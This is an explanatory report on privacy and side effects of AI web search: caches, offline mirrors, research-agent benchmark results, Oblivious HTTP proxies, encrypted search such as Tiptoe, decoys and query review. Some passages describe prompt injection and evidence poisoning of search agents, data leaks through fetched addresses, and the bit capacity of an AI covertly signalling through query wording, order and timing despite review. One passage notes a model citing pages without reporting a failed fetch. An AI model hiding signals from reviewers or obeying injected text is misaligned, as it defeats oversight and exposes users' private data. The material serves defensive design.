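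When the author tried other models, Claude cited the right page but repeated the old limits, while ChatGPT gave the correct figures. The author inferred from Anthropic's documentation that Claude had probably read a stored copy, but couldn't find a way to bypass the cache in the Claude app. This is a single case, but it shows why a correct citation doesn't guarantee current information.

A citation doesn't prove that the system opened the page. If a developer on Bedrock leaves external access on without having permission to use it, Amazon refuses every attempt to open a page, even if its cache has a copy. The model can still answer from the short extracts in the search results and cite the pages they came from, possibly without reporting the failure to the user.

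When OpenAI's cache has no copy of a page, OpenAI recommends uploading the document, pasting its text, trying another address or using live search if the workspace allows it. A patient who wants to paste the text of a clinic's leaflet usually has to open it in her own browser first. The clinic's server then logs her network address, whereas it would have logged OpenAI's if ChatGPT had fetched the page live.

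## Searching a fixed copy of the web

An organisation that doesn't want to depend on an AI company's cache can keep its own copy of part of the web. If the copy and its search engine are on machines with no outside connection, an AI system can search the copy without anyone outside the organisation learning of it. Researchers have built several of these offline copies, mainly because live search results change too often for a fair comparison of AI systems. Their tests also give some idea of how much a system loses without the live web.

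### How to build a mirror

The builder first needs a crawl, a collection of pages that a program has saved by following links. Few builders make their own, because organisations such as Common Crawl publish large ones. Cleaning software then extracts the text and discards spam and duplicate pages.

Next the builder creates an index, which lets a program find relevant pages without reading all of them. The builder also chooses a retriever, the program that ranks pages for each query. BM25, a traditional retriever, favours pages that contain the query's words, especially rare ones. An embedding retriever uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A query for "lithium side effects" can then find a page headed "adverse reactions to mood stabilisers", even though the heading shares no words with the query.

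*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind. Its embedding model represents each page by 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, 87 million pages would take up about 356 gigabytes. Comparing a query with every page would be slow, so the index links similar pages and the software follows those links towards the best matches. This method finds 90–95% of the ten pages that a full comparison would rank highest. The AI system gets two commands, one to search and one to fetch the stored text of a page by its original address.

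DeepResearchGym also runs as a public service whose operators receive users' queries, though they promise not to log them without consent. A user needs to install both the software and the pages locally to have a strictly offline mirror.

Mirrors vary widely in size. Ning and colleagues used ClueWeb22-B, which contains the most visited pages from a crawl of about 10 billion, and part of FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl's releases. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a Wikipedia download. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used ClimbMix, which Nvidia assembled to train language models.

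| Collection | Documents |
|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 |
| English Wikipedia, November 2023 | 6.1 million |
| ClueWeb22-B, English pages | about 87 million |
| FineWeb, December 2024 crawl | over 180 million |
| ClimbMix | 553 million |

Even the index for ClimbMix is only 559 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. A small mirror does not need an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an agent searched the BrowseComp-Plus pages with ordinary command-line tools, although Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues note that this approach runs into difficulties as collections grow.

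### BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (August 2025) is a test for research agents that comes with its own pages to search. Its questions are from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test with 1,266 questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. In one, the agent must find the title of a publication on cultural traditions, science and cooking, given a few facts about its three authors.

To collect the pages, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026, conference version) gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed on 124 questions. For another 137, at least one page couldn't be downloaded. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and looking for missing evidence, and approved 830.

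The researchers then added pages that look relevant but don't help. They used another model to split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google through a company called SerpAPI, and downloaded up to 100 results for each. On average, a question has about 6 supporting pages and 76 distracting ones.

They tested each model without search, with BM25 and with an embedding retriever called Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Each search returned the beginnings of five pages.

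| Model | Correct without search | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embeddings | Searches per question, BM25 | Searches per question, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

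The better retriever more than doubled Claude Opus 4's score and slightly reduced the number of searches for most models. Finding the right pages was the main difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions with the embedding retriever, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the supporting pages.

BM25 may be more capable than these scores suggest. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that BM25 can find most of the needed pages if it is well configured and returns enough results.

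Agents have improved quickly on this test. The highest score in Tevatron's official results table, which runs to February 2026, is 80%. Vuong and colleagues have since reached 94.9% with GPT-5.4. Their software ranks whole passages but gives the model only the most relevant snippet of each. The model can then request more of the surrounding text.

### How much a general mirror would cover

An agent that scores 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus has shown that it can find pages deliberately included in the benchmark's collection for it to find. The score doesn't measure how often a general mirror would contain the answer to a new question.

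When Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million educational web pages to the collection, Qwen3-32B's score with the embedding retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. The supporting pages were still in the collection, so this tested only whether the model could find them among more distracting pages.

Other researchers looked for BrowseComp's answers in collections not built for the purpose. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) identified 232 of the 1,266 questions, or 18%, whose answers English Wikipedia alone could fully support. GPT-5.4 with Vuong and colleagues' software answered 51.3% of those correctly. A mirror of Wikipedia would therefore have led to about 119 correct and supported answers, or 9% of the original test.

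Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues searched ClimbMix for pages to support the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. ClimbMix has more than 5,000 times as many documents as BrowseComp-Plus, but it fully supported only 37 of the questions as written. They kept another 43, for a total of 80, after correcting or removing a clue, narrowing the question or, in one case, changing the answer.

The researchers dropped questions because of missing pages, and also rejected those that might have a second correct answer. BrowseComp deliberately uses obscure facts. A general mirror would surely do better on a common topic such as the side effects of lithium, but these tests don't measure how much better.

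Models can also answer from memory, which makes a mirror look more useful than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 85.0% of the 80 questions with ClimbMix and 52.5% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes checking for this by deleting all the supporting pages from BrowseComp-Plus and letting agents search what is left. An organisation could run the same check on its own mirror.

### Comparisons with live search

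Ning and colleagues ran five research systems on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs, first with each system's usual commercial search service and then with ClueWeb22. They measured how many of the main points from pages Bing's users had clicked appeared in each system's report. Four of the five systems covered more of these points with the fixed copy. GPT-Researcher's coverage, for example, rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but its citations supported its claims slightly less well.

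The test favours the fixed copy, because the reference pages come from ClueWeb22 and a live search service might return equally good pages that the test doesn't count. The test shows that a fixed copy can work about as well as live search when the copy covers the subject.

GPT-5 answered 59.9% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with Google, a score between those of the two offline retrievers. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they set up the Google test, so the small difference from BM25's 55.9% may not mean much. On the live web, an agent may also find a page that contains the answers to a published test.

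*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing longer reports. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% with a Wikipedia download from July 2026 and 36.5% with live search. But the researchers built their scoring criteria from Wikipedia, and the offline version also followed a different research procedure. Claude Opus 5 with live search got the highest score in the study, 57.0%.

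All three comparisons used either questions that the fixed collection was known to answer or criteria drawn from the same source, so none of them measures the loss on whatever questions people ask later.

### Effects during use

An offline mirror removes the same effects on site logs, ad auctions and hostile sites as a read-only cache does. It also hides the query from the AI company that would otherwise run the cache and from any other outside search operator, so the query can't affect public search statistics.

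Searching a fixed copy keeps queries private only if every part of the system runs locally. Vuong and colleagues got their best results from GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI received the questions and the model's queries even though the pages were in a fixed collection. An organisation that wants to keep its queries private also has to run the AI model locally, along with any embedding model that processes queries. It should also store pages as plain text, because a full browser may contact other sites when it opens a saved page.

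The organisation that runs the mirror can still read the queries. If a hospital gives its staff an AI system with an offline mirror, the hospital's administrators may be able to see who asked about lithium in pregnancy.

The answer still affects its reader. A patient may change her dose because of it, or follow a link in it to the live site. DeepResearchGym makes such visits less necessary, because readers can check a citation against the stored copy, which shows the text the system used even if the live page has changed.

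### Effects of the crawl

Somebody had to visit these pages to copy them. Chen and colleagues downloaded theirs with Selenium, a program that controls a full browser. The browser could run the pages' scripts, which could then request ads. In the earlier example, 10,000 pages with three ad spaces each cost advertisers $120. At those prices, 100,000 such pages would cost them $1,200, unless somebody recognised the visits as automated.

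Seven Google queries for each of the 830 questions comes to about 5,800 searches, each returning up to 100 results. If SerpAPI took the results from ordinary results pages, as rank trackers do, the searches could also have added up to 580,000 impressions to site owners' Search Console reports.

But those effects don't grow with use. A single run of GPT-5 on all 830 questions makes about 18,000 searches with the embedding retriever, more than three times the number sent to Google, and anyone can repeat the run without visiting the original sites again. This is especially useful for training, where a model may attempt the same question many times. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) describes a mirror built for training, mainly to save money. Its builders used a GPT model to write likely queries, fetched the resulting pages in advance and added Wikipedia.

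Collecting pages for particular questions reveals those questions to the search operator. Google received the BrowseComp-Plus questions in pieces while Chen and colleagues were building the collection. If a hospital built a mirror by searching for everything its patients had asked about, the search operator would still receive those questions, only earlier than it would through live searches. A general crawl such as ClueWeb22 reveals nothing about later questions, but it is less likely to contain an obscure answer.

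A mirror also doesn't necessarily reduce the load on websites. If an organisation asks 1,000 questions a month and its AI system opens 20 pages for each, it makes 240,000 visits a year. If the organisation instead crawled 87 million pages itself, that would equal more than 360 years of visits. The load falls only if many people share a crawl or the organisation uses an existing one. Downloading all of Wikipedia also puts load on Wikimedia's servers, but it doesn't reveal which articles anyone will read.

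### Hostile text in the copy

A mirror, like an AI company's cache, can contain prompt injections and false claims. Software that removes spam and duplicates may keep a well-written page that contains a hidden instruction.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) uses a fixed collection to study false claims about products and brands. The researchers added 770 misleading pages to 72,039 ordinary ones, about 1% of the total, and varied how the pages presented the same false claims. An agent can be misled this way without a live connection, because it only has to find a stored page and accept its claims.

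A mirror makes an attacker's task harder. The hostile page has to be online before the crawl, and its author can't see whether an AI system has read the stored copy, or change that copy in response. Paul's fake coffee shop showed its security check only to visitors labelled Claude-User, so a crawler with another label would have stored a harmless page. The mirror's operator can also search all the copies for known attacks and delete them. Until the operator deletes a hostile page, it stays in the mirror even if its author has taken the original down.

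### Requests for missing pages

If the mirror doesn't contain the clinic's lithium leaflet, the AI system can report that it found nothing, or the operator can let it ask for the page.

If a patient's question leads the system to request a clinic's web page that is missing from the copy, that request is a new output. Somebody at the organisation may read it before the patient gets an answer, and if the operator fetches the page, the clinic's server logs a visit. If software fetches whatever address the system writes, the mirror becomes a delayed read-through cache, and an attacker can use prompt injection to leak private data through it.

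The operator can limit this by giving the system less to choose from. The table shows the most a hostile owner could learn from one request, ignoring its timing. It uses the earlier example of an address with 220 free characters and assumes the owner has one site with 1,000 pages.

| How the operator adds pages | What the hostile owner could learn |
|---|---|
| Fetches any address the system writes | 1,320 bits |
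| Fetches one page that the system picks from a list of the site's 1,000 pages | about 10 bits |
| Copies the whole site if the system asks for any part of it | 1 bit |
| Updates the mirror on a fixed schedule | 0 bits |

When the operator copies a whole site, its owner can tell that someone wanted something from it, but not which page the system needed. However, copying the whole site puts more load on it, and an attacker who runs many sites could still learn something from which ones the operator copied.

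If the operator decides in advance what to copy and when, for example the new Wikipedia download on the first of each month, the system's lookups have no influence on any site's log. This holds only if nobody uses failed searches to plan the next crawl, since the crawler would then request pages because the system had searched for them, and sites would log those requests.

The mirror lags behind the live web. With monthly updates, a corrected leaflet takes about 15 days on average to reach it. Scheduled updates never add a page that the schedule doesn't cover, however many patients need it. Adding pages on demand fills exactly the gaps that matter to users, so the additions reveal what users want.

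An operator could compromise by adding a page only after, say, 50 people have needed it. An address containing one patient's medicines would then normally stay out of the copy. The operator would have to count people rather than requests, because one AI system could otherwise reach the threshold by requesting the page 50 times. A prompt injection that reached 50 users could also get a page added, but only if the system wrote the same address each time, so the address could contain little of anyone's private information.

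*UniACE* (2026) shows how easily a project meant to work offline can return to the live web. It aimed to run all of BrowseComp locally and started with the material for 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The remaining questions lacked usable pages, in some cases because the original addresses had expired, so *UniACE* used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 as agents to browse the live web. This does little harm when the test questions are already published. In a hospital, the questions with missing pages would probably be the most unusual, and so the most likely to identify a patient.

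### Questions a mirror can't answer

A mirror has no information about events after its last crawl. Ning and colleagues list this as a limitation of DeepResearchGym, whose newer collection ends in December 2024. A patient needs a live source to find out whether a manufacturer has recalled her tablets this week or whether the clinic is open today.

Some answers don't exist on any page until somebody asks for them. Chen and colleagues removed 42 BrowseComp questions that required distances from Google Maps. Nobody can save a page for every pair of places, so the agent would need live access to the map service or a stored map with software to calculate distances. Train connections and insurance quotes raise the same problem.

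Some existing pages don't copy well. BrowseComp-Plus contains only text, so it leaves out most of what interactive pages, videos and some PDF files contain. Public crawls also usually miss pages behind a login. An organisation can add its own documents to the copy, but a hospital that does this would still lack a patient's record at another hospital.

Searching a mirror can't easily show that something doesn't exist. If a patient asks whether any study has linked two medicines to a rare reaction and the search finds nothing, the study may be missing from the mirror, or the retriever may have missed it. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues faced this problem when checking whether questions had only one correct answer. They treated a failed search as inconclusive and rejected questions that had a plausible alternative answer they couldn't rule out. A failed live search is also inconclusive, but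 live search covers more of the web.

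## Query proxies, private search and reviewed queries

If a patient wants to know whether a manufacturer has recalled her lithium tablets this week, her AI system has to send a live query, because a mirror won't have that information. Outsiders may then learn who asked, what she asked, and that a query was sent at all. Most remedies address only one of these. The table shows how four of them work against the search operator.

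| Method | Hides who asked? | Hides what was asked? | Hides that anything was asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query proxy, which forwards many people's queries | yes | no | no |
| Private search, which works on an encrypted query | no | yes | no |
| Decoy queries, sent along with the real one | no | partly | no |
| Review before release | no | partly, if the reviewer rewords the query | only if the reviewer rejects the query |

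Besides the search operator, the company that carries the network traffic can learn a surprising amount without reading any queries.

### What a network observer can work out

Some people run an AI system on their own computer so that an AI company doesn't see their questions. If the system browses the live web, its traffic goes out through their own internet connection. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested whether an internet provider or an employer's firewall could reconstruct the questions from that traffic.

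They assumed that the observer knows the name of each site, the time of the visit and the amount of data, but not the full addresses, the search queries or the contents of pages. The observer first runs a similar agent on public prompts and records which sites it visits. The observer then gives a language model five of these records with their prompts as examples, and the model guesses the prompt behind a new record.

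Research agents are good targets for this attack because they visit many sites. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, opened an average of 146 addresses on 70 sites for each prompt in the main test. GPT-4 rated how well the guesses matched 20 original prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guesses scored 0.77 for the user's goal and 0.74 for the kind of source needed, but only 0.52 for the meaning of the specific subjects.

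The scale behind these scores is designed to credit a guess that would send an agent to similar sites, so the scores don't mean that the observer recovered three-quarters of the prompts. For example, a guess about work visas in southern Europe would get credit when the user had asked about digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. Even with only 2% of the sites, or one or two per prompt, the model scored 0.35 for the goal. Two other agents, AutoGen and Browser-Use, leaked less, with scores of about 0.55.

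The names of the sites accounted for most of the scores. Adding visit times did not consistently improve them, while adding full addresses raised the score for the goal to 0.81.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether an observer could profile a user over a week. They invented people with 32 traits each, chose five traits per person, and had a model write prompts that reflected them, openly or indirectly. After seven sessions, the attack typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, and 19 in the worst cases. It scored 0.98 on health insurance and 0.90 on whether the person was a veteran, though a model could do well on the second by always guessing "no", since most people aren't veterans. Because the prompts were written to contain some of the traits, real users may reveal less, or do so more slowly.

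One defence was to visit fewer sites. When the agent visited a tenth as many, the score for the user's goal fell to 0.61, while a model's rating of the agent's reports barely changed, from 8.55 to 8.54. Most of the visits had therefore added to the leak without improving the reports.

The attack assumes that the user has no virtual private network (VPN), encrypted DNS or encrypted opening message of the kind the IETF standardised in 2026. A VPN hides the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN company can see them. An AI system in a data centre also hides the sites from the patient's internet provider, which can see only her connection to the AI company.

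### A query proxy step by step

An ordinary proxy hides the patient's network address from the search operator, but the proxy's operator knows who sent each query and may be able to read it. *RFC 9458*, by Thomson and Wood, defines Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard that divides this knowledge between two companies. One runs a relay, which forwards messages, and the other runs a gateway, which decrypts them for the search engine.

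Suppose the patient searches for "lithium tablets recall". The patient's computer already has the gateway's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the gateway can decrypt. The computer encrypts the whole request with this key and sends it to the relay. The relay forwards it from its own network address, and the gateway decrypts it and passes the query to the search engine. The gateway then encrypts the results so that only the patient's computer can read them, and sends them back through the relay.

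The relay's operator can see the patient's network address and the time and size of the message, but can't read the query. The gateway's operator can read the query but sees only the relay's address, and can't tell which queries came from the same computer because the computer encrypts each one afresh. If the two operators compared records, they could match the encrypted messages and connect the patient with her query, so the standard requires different organisations to run the relay and the gateway.

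The request itself can still identify her, because a proxy doesn't remove a name, an unusual combination of illnesses or a login cookie from it. Thomson and Wood also warn that somebody who watches both sides of the relay may match messages by their timing. Padding makes messages harder to tell apart by size, and heavy traffic through the relay makes each message harder to pick out. The relay can also delay messages, but the standard says it should do this only if users at least know about the delay.

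The search operator has to cooperate by running a gateway or accepting requests from one. Thomson and Wood list search queries as a possible use but note that this requirement limits where the protocol can be applied. According to the PrivacyTools wiki, Google has contracted with Fastly to provide a relay for an experimental advertising technology, and Apple says it uses the protocol in Enhanced Visual Search. A related protocol, available from The RFC Archive, applies the same division to DNS queries.

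Oblivious HTTP also protects the patient only if the AI system runs on her own computer or her organisation's. If she uses ChatGPT, OpenAI acts as an ordinary proxy, because its machines write the query and it already knows who asked.

### Why search statistics still count the query

The gateway sends the search engine an ordinary, readable query. The search engine can record it, choose advertisements for it and count an impression for each site in the results, just as it would without the proxy. A query proxy would not have kept the leaked ChatGPT prompts out of site owners' Search Console reports, because the private details were in the text of the queries.

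A relay might even make the counts less accurate, because Google's filters for repeated searches and rare queries depend on telling users apart. If 50 queries for "lithium tablets recall" arrive through a relay, the search operator can't easily tell whether they came from 50 patients or one AI system. It could leave them all out, which would protect its statistics but ignore any real interest, or count them all and risk inflating the term's count.

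### Searching without revealing the query

Private search hides the words of a query from the search engine. The simplest way to do this is to download the whole collection and search it locally, as with a mirror. Cryptographers have also found a way to hide the query while leaving the collection on the server, but it requires much more computation.

*Intuitive Understanding of Quantum Computation and Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2020) explains the basic method. Suppose a server holds four leaflets, and the patient wants the third. Her computer encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 so that nobody else can tell the 1 from the zeros. With this type of encryption, the server can multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one and add up the results without decrypting anything. Each leaflet is stored as a large number, so the server multiplies it by the encrypted number in the same position on the list,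 then adds the four products. Three of them are encrypted zeros, so the total is the third leaflet in encrypted form, which only the patient's computer can decrypt.

*Private Web Search with Tiptoe* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023) extended this from fetching an item to searching for one. Tiptoe represents the query and each page by lists of numbers, as an embedding retriever does. To score a page, it multiplies each number in the query's list by the corresponding number in the page's list and adds the products. If the query is (3, 1), a page with (2, 0) scores 6 and a page with (1, 4) scores 7, so the second page matches better. The server knows the pages' numbers and needs only multiplication and addition, so it can calculate the scores from the encrypted query.

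Sending back a score for each of hundreds of millions of pages would take too much data. Tiptoe therefore groups pages on similar subjects into clusters, and the patient's computer has a list of the clusters' central points. A search then takes these steps:

1. Her computer turns the query into numbers and picks the nearest cluster, perhaps one about psychiatric drugs.
2. It prepares a long list with a section for each cluster, puts the query's numbers in the chosen section and zeros in all the others, and encrypts the entire list.
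3. The servers calculate with every page in the collection. The zeros cancel out the other clusters, so only scores for the chosen cluster come back.
4. Her computer decrypts the scores, picks the best page, and uses the method from the leaflet example to fetch a batch of addresses that includes it.

The servers have to process every page because skipping one would reveal that it was irrelevant. The query, the cluster and the results stay hidden from the servers, but they can still record when a search takes place and, unless the patient also uses a proxy, her network address.

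With private search, the operator can count searches but has no terms to put into search statistics or autocomplete, and it cannot tell which sites appeared in the results. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that it could still sell advertisements by letting the user's computer pick a suitable one privately, though the choice would stay private only until the user clicked on the advertisement.

### What Tiptoe costs and how well it works

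Henzinger and colleagues tested Tiptoe on about 360 million web pages, using 45 servers. A user would wait 2.7 seconds for results, and each search cost about $0.003. A search used as much computing as one processor core does in 145 seconds, along with 56.9 MiB of network traffic, three-quarters of it before the user typed anything. The researchers estimated that Coeus, an earlier private search system, would have cost about $4 per query on the same collection. According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, reviewers who checked Tiptoe's software awarded it a badge for reproduced results.

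An AI system needs more than one search, however. GPT-5 made about 22 per question on BrowseComp-Plus. With Tiptoe, 22 searches would cost only 7 cents but use about 1.2 GiB of traffic. The user's machine would also need about 14 minutes to prepare, since each search requires fresh encrypted data that took 38 seconds to prepare in the test. It could do this in advance, as long as the collection didn't change in the meantime.

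Tiptoe's bigger problem is the quality of its results. On a standard test with real Bing queries, Henzinger and colleagues report that the best page appeared at position 7.7 on average, compared with 6.7 for a classic keyword method and 2.3 for a leading search system without privacy. These averages come from a score that gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on, and 0 if the page is missing, so a system can average 7.7 even if it often misses the best page. Tiptoe picked the cluster containing the best page for only about 35% of queries. For the rest, that page wasn't among its 100 results.

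Tiptoe works best on general subjects such as "knee pain" and worst on exact strings such as a street address or phone number. A patient could probably use it to find pages about lithium's side effects, but it might not find a notice about a specific batch number.

The computation needed for each search grows in proportion to the size of the collection. For 8 billion pages, Henzinger and colleagues estimate about 1,900 core-seconds and 140 MiB per search. *CYCLOSA* (2018) raises a more practical objection to encrypted search in general, that people would have to switch to a new search engine. A proxy or decoys can work with the one they already use.

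### Newer private search systems

*A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compared Tiptoe and three other schemes on the same data and hardware. Tiptoe gave the strongest privacy but took about 190 times as long as an unencrypted search, on a collection of only 100,000 passages. EMVP, which encrypts the query but reveals its cluster, was about four times slower than an unencrypted search. Much of Tiptoe's extra time thus goes into hiding the cluster, and with it the subject of the query. Hiding the subject may be what matters most to the patient, since a search in a cluster about psychiatric drugs already reveals a good deal about her.

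Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, accept a similar compromise. The user's computer sends a blurred version of the query, which the server uses to choose a few hundred to a few thousand candidates. Only the ranking of those candidates uses encryption. With 2.68 million passages and a very fast connection, the method added 0.38 seconds to an AI system's response time. It hides the details of a query, but the server can still distinguish queries on different topics.

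Other designs have different drawbacks. *Wally* (2024) hides each query among other users' queries, so it needs many users. According to Hua and colleagues, a Pacmann user's computer downloads 59.6 GB to prepare for searches of a collection of 100 million items, then exchanges another 399 MB after every query. Tiptoe's index for 360 million pages takes up 48 GiB, so a user willing to download as much as Pacmann requires might do better to keep an index at home and send no queries.

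*Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) reports that Panther, which also protects the owner's collection from the user, took 18 seconds and 284 MB to search 10 million items. *Holo-NN* (October 2026) reports 6.6 seconds and 265 MB for 300,000 items on a six-core processor. All these tests used smaller collections than Tiptoe's. *PILLAR* (2026) addresses private keyword lookup, where Tiptoe is weakest, and *Amora* (2026) focuses on reducing traffic.

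Henzinger and colleagues estimate that Tiptoe's traffic would fall sharply, to about 1 MiB per search, if two companies each ran a server and never shared what they received. The patient's privacy would then depend on the companies not colluding, as it does with Oblivious HTTP.

### Opening the page afterwards

Private search returns a list of addresses. If the AI system then opens the manufacturer's recall notice in the usual way, the visit has all the effects of an ordinary fetch. An agent that searches privately and then opens pages on 70 sites still gives the observer in the study by Jeong and colleagues nearly everything needed for the attack.

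The server could also deliver the page privately, using the method from the leaflet example, as Coeus does for Wikipedia articles. Doing this for the whole web would take a lot of computation, because the server has to process the full text of every page. In Tiptoe, a page's list of numbers is less than 4% of the size of the page, so the server would have to process at least 25 times as much data as it does with the lists. The pages would also have to be stored copies, because the server would need the address to fetch a live page, and the site would log the visit.

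### Decoy queries

A user who can't hide a query from the search operator can try to disguise it by sending decoy queries as well. TrackMeNot, an older browser tool, sends made-up searches along with real ones. If an AI system searches for "lithium in pregnancy" and four unrelated health questions, the operator receives all five and has to guess which one is real.

The real queries may be easy to guess, because the patient keeps returning to lithium over several weeks while random decoys change the subject each time. Henzinger and colleagues cite research in which search operators could still link queries and identify the users who sent them. Decoys on related subjects are more convincing, but they leave the general subject visible.

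Jeong and colleagues tested decoys against their network observer. For each real prompt, a language model wrote others on neighbouring subjects, and the agent researched them all at once. For example, a question about recognising depression and finding help for a friend could be sent with one comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep. One decoy reduced the observer's score for the user's goal from 0.77 to 0.61, and five reduced it to 0.57. Shuffling all the visits together was meant to be a stronger defence but worked less well, reducing the score only to 0.65 with five decoys. Decoys from an invented person with conflicting traits reduced the median score for job-related traits by 24% but did not affect the score for behavioural traits.

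Decoys give the user some privacy, but each one also has all the effects of a real lookup. At 146 addresses per prompt, an agent that adds five decoys to each real lookup opens about 876 addresses, 730 of them only to confuse an observer. The sites bear the extra load, and their owners may count the decoys as visits from real readers. Decoy searches can also inflate the figures in Search Console and, if many people use the same ones, in Google Trends.

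Letting the AI system choose the decoy queries also gives it more output that it could use to send a signal. Five decoys with 64 possible wordings each could carry up to 30 bits. Having a separate program draw the decoys at random from a fixed list avoids this.

### Review before release

A person or program can also check each query before it leaves the organisation, then release, reword or reject it. A rejected query has no effect on any search engine or website, which neither a proxy nor encryption can achieve.

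Reviewers can easily spot a name, a date of birth or a patient number, and they can also recognise queries that disclose something without naming anyone. *Private web search* (Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides on Tiptoe, gives real examples such as "ballet knee problem" and "application forms us citizen". A reviewer might shorten the first to "knee problem", which removes the reference to ballet but may also exclude results about dancers' injuries. Removing "lithium" from the patient's query would likewise protect her but make the search useless.

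Queries are harder to judge one at a time when they disclose something only in combination. A query about lithium, another about pregnancy and a third about a small town's maternity clinic might each pass review, but together they could identify a patient, so the reviewer needs to see the earlier queries.

The reviewer can't tell from an innocent wording why the system chose it over another. Suppose the system needs three queries, each on a different subject, and has 20 relevant subjects to choose from. That gives 1,140 combinations, or about 10.2 bits. As in the earlier example about Jupiter's moons, it can word each query in 64 acceptable ways, which adds 18 bits. It can also send the queries in any of six orders (2.6 bits) and choose which minute of the hour to send them (5.9 bits). The table shows the most that these choices could signal to the search operator.

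| Procedure | Capacity |
|---|---|
| The reviewer approves each query unchanged and releases it at once | 36.6 bits |
| The reviewer also holds the queries and releases them on the hour in random order | 28.2 bits |
| A program also rewrites each query in a standard wording | 10.2 bits |
| A person chooses the three subjects without the system's advice | 0 bits |

Approving queries doesn't by itself change how much the system could signal through them. Holding the queries removes what it could signal through their timing and order, but standardizing their wording makes the biggest difference. For example, the program could replace synonyms with one agreed term and put the words in alphabetical order. This would make some searches worse, because word order and exact phrases sometimes matter.

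Batching also makes it harder to connect queries with people. If a hospital releases 200 patients' queries together from one network address, the search operator can't use their timing to work out which queries came from the same patient. But people usually research in steps, because one result may suggest the next query. With hourly releases, three successive queries could take up to three hours, which is too slow for a patient who wants to know whether to take tonight's tablet.

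A human reviewer is also slow and expensive. At 10 seconds per query, checking GPT-5's 22 searches would take nearly four minutes for each question. The reviewer would also read every patient's private queries, and the system's output could influence another person before anyone had read its answer. A program avoids many of these problems, and OpenAI's Safe Url already checks some of ChatGPT's searches for information from the conversation. The patient could also approve her own queries, since she knows what they might disclose, but she may stop reading them after the first few.
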